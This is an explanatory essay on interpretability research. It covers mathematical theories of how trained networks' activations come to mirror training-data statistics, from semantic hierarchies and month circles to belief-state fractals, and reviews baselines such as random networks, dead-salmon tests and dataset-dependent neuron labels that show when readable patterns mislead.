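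The February paper ends with another large inference, from text to the world, when it describes chunks as "a structured reflection of the world within artificial minds". Its experiments compare activity with letters, words and parts of speech, which are all features of the input. A model's activity could match these features closely even if the model were wrong about the world. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns of a similar error in science, where researchers may mistake a mechanism found in a model for one in the field the model describes. It recommends treating such findings as hypotheses to test independently.

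Some of this work may be under way. Wu's March 2026 CV lists one student project on hierarchies of concepts in language models and another on chunks that encode bias, but no published follow-up to the NeurIPS paper.

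## Why would training make activity resemble the data?

Wu and colleagues compared patterns of activity with patterns in text, but their experiments don't explain why training should make the two similar. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce prediction errors, without any reference to categories, calendars or hidden causes. Three mathematical theories show how a resemblance can still arise. Each derives a predicted arrangement of activation vectors from a statistic of the training data, which makes these theories easier to test than the Reflection Hypothesis, which doesn't specify what form the resemblance should take.

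### Broad categories before fine ones

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network with one hidden layer. The hidden activity is h = W¹x and the output is ŷ = W²h, where x is the input and W¹ and W² are the weights of the two layers. The network has no rectifier or other nonlinear function, so the single matrix W²W¹ would give the same output. But having two layers changes how the network learns, because the correction to each layer depends on the weights in the other.

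The network's task is to list the properties of an item. This table adapts an example from the paper:

| Property | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose that each item has its own input unit and that all four come up equally often. The input-output correlation matrix, which records how strongly each item goes with each property, is then this table times a constant. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits any matrix into modes. Each mode links a pattern over the items to a pattern over the properties, and its singular value s measures how much of the matrix it accounts for. The table has four modes:

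| Mode | Pattern over canary, salmon, oak, rose | Singular value | Time until half learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All living things | (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.5 |
| Animals against plants | (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.2 |
| Canary against salmon | (1, −1, 0, 0)/√2 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Oak against rose | (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2 | 1 | 3.5 |

The singular values can be calculated by counting shared properties. The canary has three properties and shares two with the salmon and one with each plant. For animals against plants, this gives 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3, and the singular value is the square root, √3. For canary against salmon, it gives 3 − 2 = 1, so the singular value is 1. The broad distinction is stronger because more items and more properties contribute to it.

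If the initial weights are small, the network learns each mode independently. The strength a of a mode grows according to

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because a is tiny, then speeds up, and stops when a reaches s. The result is an S-shaped curve, and the time it takes to rise is roughly proportional to 1/s. The last column of the table gives the time, in units of τ, at which each mode reaches half its final strength from a starting value of 0.001. The network learns to separate animals from plants well before it separates canaries from salmon.

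The hidden activity goes through the same stages. An item's coordinate along each mode is √a times its entry in the mode's pattern. At first the four items have almost the same hidden vector. Then the animals' vectors separate from the plants', and later the two animals' vectors separate from each other. At the end of training, the canary's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.37 with the salmon's and 0.14 with the oak's.

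The data alone determine these similarities, but not the activity of a single unit. The solution determines the hidden vectors only up to a rotation, which depends on the random starting weights. Two training runs would produce the same angles between items, but a given unit might mix the modes in different proportions. The meaningful structure in this network is therefore at the population level. The argument doesn't carry over directly to networks with rectifiers, because a rectifier acts on each unit separately, so rotations are no longer all equivalent.

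The theory also predicts temporary errors. The network's estimate of whether a salmon flies is the sum of the modes' contributions. The first mode contributes 0.25 once learned, because one in four living things flies. The second adds 0.25, because half the animals fly. The canary-against-salmon mode subtracts 0.5, which brings the total to the correct value of zero, but the network learns that mode last. Before then, the estimate rises to about 0.38. Saxe and colleagues compare such errors to children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones.

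Weak regularities may not leave any trace. In a larger and noisier world, suppose that a category covers K_o of N_o objects and K_f of N_f features. Members have each of the category's features with probability p, while the background rate is q. Saxe and colleagues define the category's coherence as

C = (p − q)²/(q(1 − q)) × K_o K_f/√(N_o N_f)

and show that the network learns nothing about the category unless C exceeds 1. With 1,000 objects, 1,600 features and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 objects and 40 features has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it. For 30 objects and 30 features the value is 0.71, and the category is lost in the noise. Activity should therefore mirror the strong regularities in the data, and some real ones will be missing.

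The derivation assumes linear units, small initial weights, slow learning and inputs that are uncorrelated with each other. The order of learning also depends on having two layers. A single-layer network learns every mode at the same pace, so it never goes through a stage of predicting that salmon fly. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to a simplified model of next-token prediction, where concepts again correspond to the main components of the training statistics. The order also depended on the loss in that model, which learned all the components simultaneously when the loss reweighted the errors.

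Saxe and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network as evidence that the theory applies beyond linear networks. The network first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. The match is qualitative, and the network was small. Someone also had to supply the table of properties, whereas a language model gets only text.

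### What word2vec learns from word counts

The second theory begins with word2vec, a 2013 method that learns a vector for each word from text. It adjusts the vectors so that those of words that occur near each other point in similar directions and those of random pairs do not. It uses only how often pairs of words occur together. If P_ij is the probability of finding words i and j in the same short stretch of text, and P_i and P_j are the frequencies of the two words, the ratio P_ij/(P_i P_j) measures how often the pair occurs relative to chance.

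Researchers already knew that with enough dimensions, the dot products of word2vec's vectors would equal the logarithm of this ratio. In practice there are a few hundred dimensions for many thousands of words, so the vectors can only approximate it, and it was not known which approximation training would find. Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answered this for a close relative of word2vec. They replaced its loss with an approximation that is accurate for small dot products, and chose weights for the word pairs that simplify it further. Apart from constants, the loss becomes

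‖WWᵀ − M*‖², with M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

Each row of W is a word's vector, so WWᵀ is the table of all dot products, and training makes this table as close as possible to M*. A pair of words that occurs together three times as often as expected by chance has an M* of 2(3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 1, close to the logarithm of 3, which is about 1.1. A pair that never occurs together has an M* of −2, whereas the logarithm would be minus infinity. This matters because a direct fit to the logarithms wastes most of its capacity on rare pairs.

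Training builds the word vectors from eigenvectors of M*, which are patterns over the words that M* only rescales, each by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. With d dimensions, the word vectors use the d patterns with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by √λ. When the weights start small, each pattern grows along an S-shaped curve in a time roughly proportional to 1/λ, so patterns with larger eigenvalues are learned first. The network of Saxe and colleagues behaves the same way, but it learns from a table of properties instead of word counts from ordinary text.

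Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on two billion tokens of Wikipedia, with a 10,000-word vocabulary and 200 dimensions. The simplified model completed 65.1% of a standard set of analogies (such as "man is to woman as king is to what?"), compared with 68.0% for word2vec and 8.4% for a direct fit to the logarithms. In both models, the strongest pattern corresponded to personal names, as in biographies, the second to government, and the third to geography. By the hundredth pattern, the words had no obvious theme.

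Even the strong patterns don't always match the concepts a person would look for. The difference between "went" and "going", for example, is spread over a handful of patterns, several of them related to history or change over time. As the model adds weaker patterns, it first captures more of this difference and later mostly adds noise. Not every concept has its own learned component, then, but the direction from "went" to "going" may still be usable.

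The theory differs most from real word2vec in its approximation of the loss and its weighting of word pairs, and the experiments suggest that both assumptions are fairly harmless. It also gives each word a single vector, whereas word2vec uses one vector when the word is at the centre of the window and another when it is part of the context. For random starting weights, Karkada and colleagues give a derivation that is not a full proof, though they expect it can be made rigorous.

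### Why months form a circle

When plotted, a language model's vectors for the twelve months often form a circle in calendar order. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues explain this by a symmetry in M*. How often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and hardly at all on which months they are.

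Four seasons are enough to see the effect. Suppose that M* is 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbouring seasons and 0.1 for opposite ones:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row is the row above shifted by one place, which makes the matrix circulant. Its strongest pattern is (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 1.9, but this has the same value for every season, so it can't separate them. The next two patterns, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), both have eigenvalue 0.9. Used as coordinates, they put winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), which are four points in order around a circle. The last pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), has an eigenvalue of only 0.3.

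The eigenvectors of any circulant matrix are sine and cosine waves. For months, the first pair completes one cycle per year and produces the circle. If co-occurrence decays exponentially with the gap between two months, as it roughly does in Wikipedia, the variance along the nth pair is proportional to 1/(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ measures how gradual the decay is in units of half a year. For σ = 1, the second pair, which completes two cycles per year, has about a quarter of the first pair's variance and bends the circle slightly out of its plane. The same reasoning applies to days of the week.

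Historical years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them, with ripples from the faster waves. For places, it predicts coordinates that vary slowly across the map. It also explains why a linear probe can recover a year or a latitude from the vectors, because the probe can add up the waves to approximate a straight line. The upper bound on the squared error for years is inversely proportional to the number of components the probe uses.

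Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with word vectors from Wikipedia and with the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, an open Google language model with about two billion parameters. They gave Gemma short prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and recorded the activation vector at the last token. The months formed a circle and the years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve, much as the theory predicts. For the 48 contiguous US states, the main components varied smoothly across the map, although in Gemma the researchers had to discard the first component, which separated states with two-token names from the rest. Gemma also gave similar vectors to 1735, 1835 and 1935, because each digit is a separate token. In the word vectors, the curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia covers them so heavily that the symmetry fails there.

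The months can form a circle without information from sentences that mention two of them, although a simple reading of the theory would suggest otherwise. The researchers took Wikipedia co-occurrence statistics for 25,000 words, set every co-occurrence between two months to the level expected by chance, and computed word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also have a season, and each month occurs with the words of its own season, so the order of the months is implicit in thousands of other co-occurrences. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The effect depends on compression, because vectors with as many dimensions as words could have reproduced the altered statistics exactly.

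This result matters for the Reflection Hypothesis because it shows that a readable pattern can reflect a cause shared by many words, here the time of year, even when those words appear together no more often than chance would predict. The researchers edited the table of statistics but did not retrain a language model on text without those sentences, so the result is firm for word vectors but only suggestive for models like Gemma.

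The theory doesn't account for context. In word vectors, "May" is out of place among the months because it is also a verb, and the researchers leave it out when they compute the main components. In Gemma, if the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer. Pairwise word counts can't explain that improvement, though they seem to explain the initial arrangement that later layers refine. Whether the model uses the circle to calculate with dates is a separate question that only interventions can settle.

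### Hierarchies from word counts

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) applies the same method to "is-a" relations, the kind that link the animals and plants in Saxe and colleagues' work. It uses WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a hierarchy from general to specific. In Wikipedia, M* falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in the hierarchy. For example, "tree" occurs with "plant" more often than with "organism".

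From this alone, they prove that the eigenvectors of M* have a fixed order for a regular tree. The first has the same sign for every word and carries little information about the branches. Among the eigenvectors that separate branches, the strongest splits the tree at its root, and the strongest ones for lower splits follow in order. In a small tree of organisms, the second eigenvector separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Since word2vec learns the largest eigenvalues first, it should also learn the broad split first, as the deep linear network does, but without needing anyone to supply a list of properties.

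Nava and Wyart found this order in word vectors and, to a striking degree, in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, which the model uses to score candidates for the next token. Others had explained such geometry as useful for controlling meaning, since it lets a model change "bird" to "fish" without affecting "animal". Nava and Wyart argue that word statistics are enough to produce it, without a special mechanism for hierarchies. However, their tests favour clean cases, using words with a single sense within the candidate set and balanced trees in which each branch splits in two. Unembedding vectors also don't change with context, so they resemble word2vec's vectors much more than the activity in a middle layer does.

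### Beliefs about a hidden process

The first two theories explain how a network arranges items or words, and the third concerns what it should track while processing a sequence. Suppose someone repeatedly tosses one of two coins out of sight and announces the results. Coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B 20%. After each toss, the person has a 10% chance of switching coins. To predict the next toss well, a listener needs to estimate which coin is in use.

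Suppose that the listener starts out undecided, with a probability of 0.5 for each coin, and then hears "heads". By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from coin A is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45/0.55 ≈ 0.82

The coin may have changed since, so the probability that the next toss uses A is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 ≈ 0.75. The chance of another head is then 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.2 ≈ 0.73, up from 0.55 before the first toss.

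If the next toss is tails, the probability of A drops to about 0.32. Had the tails come first and the heads second, it would be about 0.51. So it isn't enough to count heads. The listener needs the current probabilities, which summarise everything in the past that helps to predict the future. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call this summary a belief state and write the update as

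η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

η is the list of probabilities, x is the token that has just appeared, and 1 is a column of ones. Dividing by the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Each entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of emitting x and moving from one hidden state to another. For heads, the rows of the matrix are (0.81, 0.09) and (0.02, 0.18). Multiplying (0.5, 0.5) by this matrix gives (0.415, 0.135), and dividing by the total, 0.55, gives 0.75 and 0.25 again.

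The process has two hidden states, but the belief can take infinitely many values. A network that predicts well therefore needs to represent both the process that generated its data and its uncertainty about which state that process is in. Wu and colleagues found that their small networks acquired extra states in training, which fits this account if those states distinguished occurrences of the same letter that had different continuations.

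With two hidden states, a belief is a point on a line. With three, it is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. With N, it is a point in a simplex, the equivalent shape in N − 1 dimensions. Shai and colleagues predicted that the residual stream of a trained transformer would contain this shape, with each input at the position Bayes' rule assigns to it.

### A fractal in the residual stream

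Their main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. Each letter updates the observer's belief differently, mapping the whole triangle of possible beliefs onto a smaller, distorted copy inside it. After two letters there are nine copies, and after ten there are 59,049. Repeating this indefinitely produces a fractal, a shape that contains smaller versions of itself. A network's activity is unlikely to match such an intricate shape by accident.

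The researchers trained a transformer with a 64-dimensional residual stream to predict the next letter. The transformer had four layers, according to *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, an online account of the experiment. The researchers then used linear regression to map the final layer's activation vectors to the correct beliefs. When they plotted the mapped activity, it looked very much like the predicted fractal.

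A regression from 64 numbers to three might impose a shape that isn't there, so the researchers ran several controls. When they assigned the beliefs to the wrong inputs, every activation vector ended up near the centre of the triangle and the fractal disappeared. When they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the other 80%, the fractal was still clear. The control most relevant to learning tracked the fractal during training. Its detailed structure was missing early on and emerged gradually, and the fit improved as the model's predictions did.

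One weakness of Mess3 as a test is that each belief corresponds to a different set of probabilities for the next letter, which the final layer must contain in some form. A second process avoids this. It generates bits in groups of three, where the first two are random and the third indicates whether they differ. An observer at the start of a group and one who has seen the first bit should both predict 50-50 for the next bit, but their beliefs differ because the second observer must remember the first bit to predict the third.

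The process has 36 belief states. In the transformer trained on it, distances between representations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but they matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept information that is useful only for later predictions. However, the regression succeeded only when the researchers joined the activity of all the layers into one long vector, and no single layer contained the full geometry.

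Good prediction requires the information in a belief state, but it doesn't require that a linear map can recover that information. A hand-built transformer solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear geometry is therefore an empirical finding about what training tends to produce, which the theory alone does not imply. The 2024 experiments also left open whether the network computes the updates in a way that resembles Bayes' rule. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes an algorithm by which attention carries out a restricted form of the updates.

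### From hidden coins to ordinary text

In principle, belief states apply to any text, because one can describe any source of tokens as a process with hidden states if the number of states is unlimited. But nobody can write down the hidden states of English, so nobody can calculate the beliefs that a language model ought to have. A simplex with one corner for every hidden state would also have far more dimensions than a residual stream.

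Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, propose that when the hidden process consists of separate parts, a network can use fewer dimensions by keeping a belief about each part instead of one joint belief about every combination. They trained transformers on five independent processes, each with three latent dimensions, and combined the five outputs into a single token so that the parts were not visible. A joint belief needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, but five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. After training, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the activity, and the five beliefs occupied perpendicular subspaces. Models with more than enough dimensions for the joint belief gave similar results.

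The networks tended to form separate beliefs even when this made them less accurate. When parts of the data were not fully separable, the networks first learned to treat them as separate and only later added dimensions to capture the connections. If large models do the same, their activity would be easier to interpret than the complexity of language suggests, but it would also make the data look more separable than it is. All of this evidence comes from artificial sequences.

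*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) came closer to real language by adding a known hidden variable to text generated by Gemma-2-2B. As the model wrote each token, Jerpelea pushed its residual stream along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. The directions were arranged in a ring, and the choice stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring directions. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on about 102 million tokens of this text.

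A linear map from the new model's activity recovered the ideal beliefs with an R² of 0.49. It identified the current direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the ring and the exact probabilities of the steered Gemma. A control model, trained on text in which the hidden variable jumped to any of the other seven directions, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same test. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising the style of each direction, and only the remaining 0.08 suggests that the model learned the ring. Consistent with this, the two models did equally well on the part of each document before the first change of direction, where information about the ring doesn't help.

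Jerpelea also examined how the eight directions are arranged relative to one another, as distinct from the model's belief about which one is active. The circle of months is an arrangement of this kind. The average activity for each direction at first appeared to form a ring, but this could have been an artefact, because the activity might still have carried information about the previous direction, which was always a neighbour. When the analysis used only the text before the first change, the ring disappeared from the two main components. A more sensitive analysis fitted a ring to the averages in each of the 2,520 possible orders. The true order fitted best, accounting for 38% of the variance. For any eight points, the average share over all orders is two sevenths, or about 29%, so the ring seems to be real but faint.

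The evidence is weaker still for a large model trained on ordinary text. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of SAE latents whose joint activity fills a triangle or a similar shape. Several latents that respond to different contexts can produce a triangle without any mixture of beliefs, so Levinson tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single latent in the group did. Five of the 13 candidate groups passed on at least one of two sets of samples. None of the three randomly assembled groups passed according to the reported figures, but one did according to a caption in the paper. Most of the random groups were also larger than the candidate groups, so they had more single latents that could predict better than position did.

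Only one candidate also had promising results when Levinson intervened on the model. Its three corners seemed to represent writing in the third, first and second person. Pushing the activity towards a corner changed the text as intended in 42% of cases, compared with up to 36% for the random groups. But an independent model could not reliably recognise the second-person corner, even in unmodified text. The candidate also failed the prediction test in the interior of the triangle, where the model would be uncertain between the three grammatical persons and a true belief state should have the clearest advantage.

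## Can a readable pattern come from the data and not from learning?

Saxe, Karkada, Shai and their colleagues reasoned from the training data to the activity of a trained network. Reasoning from a readable pattern back to something the network has learned is less safe, because text and images already have plenty of structure, and much of it still appears in the activity of a network that has learned nothing.

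Suppose an untrained network assigns a random vector to each word: (1.1, 0.4) to "film", (0.3, −1.2) to "awful" and (−0.8, 0.5) to "lovely". The average vector is (0.7, −0.4) for "awful film" and (0.15, 0.45) for "lovely film". A probe that checks the sign of the second number can separate good reviews from bad ones, and it will keep working on new reviews that use these words. The probe learned from its labelled examples that a positive second number means a good review. The network has no information about sentiment and only gives each word the same vector every time.

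### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether the usual scores for SAEs can tell a trained transformer from a random one. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions:

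- the ordinary trained model
- the model at the very start of training, with its original random weights
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (the vectors that the model looks up for each token)
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that "cheese" never gets the same vector twice

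To score a latent, a separate language model reads passages that activate it and writes a short explanation. The model then sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges, from the explanation alone, whether the marked tokens activated the latent. The score is the probability that it ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The SAEs also reconstructed the activity of trained and random models about equally well. In the smallest models, the trained version scored noticeably higher than the random ones, which agrees with earlier work on one-layer transformers. The score is therefore informative for small models but becomes less so as models grow.

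The latents themselves differed between the trained and untrained models. One from the middle of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to the word "trainers", whether the trainers were people at a tennis club, medical simulators or running shoes. An explanation that mentions the word is easy to write and predicts the latent's activity well. One from the trained model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits if a single token accounts for all the activity, and 3 bits if eight tokens share it equally. It rose with depth in the trained models and generally stayed lower in the random ones. Some latents in the trained model had both high entropy and a good explanation, but in the random models, the more tokens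 a latent responded to, the worse its explanation tended to be.

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for the similar scores. One is that language is already in superposition when it enters the network, and random weights preserve this. If an input is a sum of feature directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists their strengths, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but not the strengths. For example, an arbitrary W with rows (1, 1) and (0, 2) turns the three directions from the earlier two-dimensional example, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), into (1, 0), (0.37, 1.74) and (−1.37, −1.74). An SAE trained on the output could find these three new directions, and each would be active on the same inputs as before.

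The other explanation is that random networks add sparse structure. An SAE needs far fewer active latents to describe artificial data in superposition than to describe plain noise, but most of this difference disappeared after both had passed through a small random network with a rectifier. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in transformers. Their noise control suggests that added structure alone can't make latents readable, since the noise also went through a whole transformer and explanations of the resulting latents did no better than guessing. Readable latents seem to need consistent inputs.

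### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the SAE instead of the network. In one version the dictionary's directions kept their random starting values. In another the encoder did, so that chance decided which contexts activate each latent. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the directions could move during training as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. These are the headline results on language models:

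| Measure | Fully trained SAE | SAE with random parts |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of latents | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen SAE matched the ordinary SAE in interpretability and came close in reconstruction, but its directions are less random than the name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to that value (0.8² + 0.6² = 1). A similarity of 0.6 is very high in a residual stream with over 2,000 dimensions, so these SAEs could still learn a good deal.

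The artificial test in the same paper is harder to dismiss because the true features were known. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four kinds of SAE on them. When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (one found 3 of the 3,200). The fourth kind, which allows only a fixed number of active latents for each input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the fourth kind recovered 43% and the others 7–9%, mainly the most common features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activity fairly well even when most of its dictionary is wrong.

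Better scores may solve part of the problem. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used photographs in which people had labelled the concepts. Scores for how well latents match these labels fell sharply when an untrained SAE replaced the trained one or random activations replaced the real ones. A score for whether each latent has a single meaning hardly changed.

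### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found areas of its brain where the signal correlated with the task. A scan divides the brain into thousands of small volumes, and the analysis tested each one separately. With a 5% threshold, 10,000 tests of pure noise produce about 500 positive results.

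Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem and a worse one. As their equivalent of the salmon, they used BERT, a Google language model from 2018, with random weights, and ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it. Some of the main components of its activity correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% threshold, and a probe also did better than guessing. They deliberately did not correct for multiple tests, and the correlations would probably vanish if they had. The worse problem is results that are far above guessing but no better than a random network would give.

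To detect these, they run the same method on B randomised copies of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 random copies match the trained network's score, p = 4/101, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under 0.05, so the test need not take much compute.

They applied it to three probing tasks. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from probes on 100 random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, because most of what a probe needs to identify a noun is available from the word itself and survives a pass through random layers.

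The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of a small Pythia model. Méloux and colleagues kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to 0.38 after the random layers. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, though by the end of the network the difference was about 25 standard deviations, too large to attribute to chance. This baseline is a narrower test than the other two, because the embeddings are themselves a product of training. Karkada and colleagues' theory predicts a rough map in word vectors, derived from word counts. The experiment shows that the later layers add little to this map, but the model could still have learned it in its embeddings.

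Méloux and colleagues regard false positives of this kind as an easier problem than the possibility that several incompatible explanations fit a network equally well. Suppose that two units, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is on if either unit is on. The network works perfectly with only A left in place, so the explanation that A alone produces the output passes the test. So does the explanation that B alone produces it, and neither is simpler. A researcher who happened to test A first would report the explanation for A. Removing one unit at a time reveals the redundancy, because the output doesn't change in either case.

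One proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher states which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure errors. For a probe, the questions might be about the sentiment of a sentence, the allowed explanations are linear functions of the activity, and the measure is the share of wrong answers. The researcher then reports how large the remaining error is, how much the result varies with the data and random seed, and which alternatives the explanation outperformed. If several explanations do equally well, the researcher should report all of them.

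Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them. They also admit that the framework doesn't stop someone from choosing questions that favour a preferred explanation, although the choice would be visible. Much of the advice is ordinary good practice in other sciences, but it is unusually easy to follow with neural networks because researchers can make a hundred copies of a network with its connections randomly rewired, which they can't do with a brain.

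### One neuron, three meanings

A pattern can also depend on which data the investigator looks at. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four sources through a trained BERT and looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated each "neuron" they studied. These "neurons" are entries of the 768-number vector that the last layer produces for the whole sentence, not hidden units of an MLP layer.

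In a set of questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to detect those about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking something out of a pocket or a briefcase. Any of the three datasets on its own would have supported a confident but wrong label for the neuron.

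Annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-ranked or randomly chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-ranked sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences, so they weren't simply imagining the patterns. But they also found one in 82% of the top-ranked sets for random directions. On average, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets.

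The explanation is largely geometric. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, distinct enough that a linear classifier can identify which dataset a sentence comes from. Within a region, similar sentences have similar vectors, so the points furthest along any direction are likely to include close neighbours that share a topic, whether or not the direction means anything. Human judgement also adds some error. One annotator found almost three times as many patterns per direction as another.

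Some meanings do hold across datasets, but the ten top sentences are a poor way to find them. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each dataset into five groups by a neuron's activity and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. By chance, this would happen 1.7% of the time (2 of the 120 possible orders). It happened for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, and for 1.9% in all four datasets at once, where chance would give less than one in ten million. The words involved were mostly very common ones such as "can", "is" and "she".

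### Simple features take up more of the activity

Researchers can also see too little, because something a network computes perfectly can hardly show in its activity. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found this problem in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024). They trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 zeros and ones to output two unrelated facts about each list: the value of a single input, which was easy, and whether the sum of four other inputs was odd or even, which was hard. The network learned to output both without error on new lists.

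They then measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature explains. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a similar network the easy feature explains over 50% and the hard one around 5%, although the output layer uses both in the same way. A plot of the two main components showed two clusters, defined entirely by the easy feature. Someone who saw only the plot would conclude that the network was doing something very simple.

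Suppose ten units take the value +1 or −1 according to the easy feature, and one unit does the same for the hard feature. The easy feature accounts for 10/11 of the variance, or 91%, and the hard one for 9%, yet the output layer can recover either perfectly from a single unit. An SAE could leave out the hard feature and lose only 9% of the variance.

Part of the bias comes from the order of learning, since networks learn easy features first. Training the network on the hard feature before introducing the easy one narrowed the gap in variance between them but didn't close it. The rest seems to come from the number of ways to compute a hard feature. "Exactly one of X and Y" can be computed as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and these produce different activity in the hidden layers. The gap disappeared when Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and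 counted the variance due to any combination of the four relevant inputs. Common features also took up more variance than rare ones. The biases appeared in transformers and image networks, though some combinations of architecture and task reversed them.

Comparing a trained network with a random one shows whether training was necessary to make a feature readable, but not whether the trained network uses the feature. In the experiment, a probe could read the easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. By the dead-salmon test alone, the feature would look like an artefact, even though the trained network needs it to produce half of its output.

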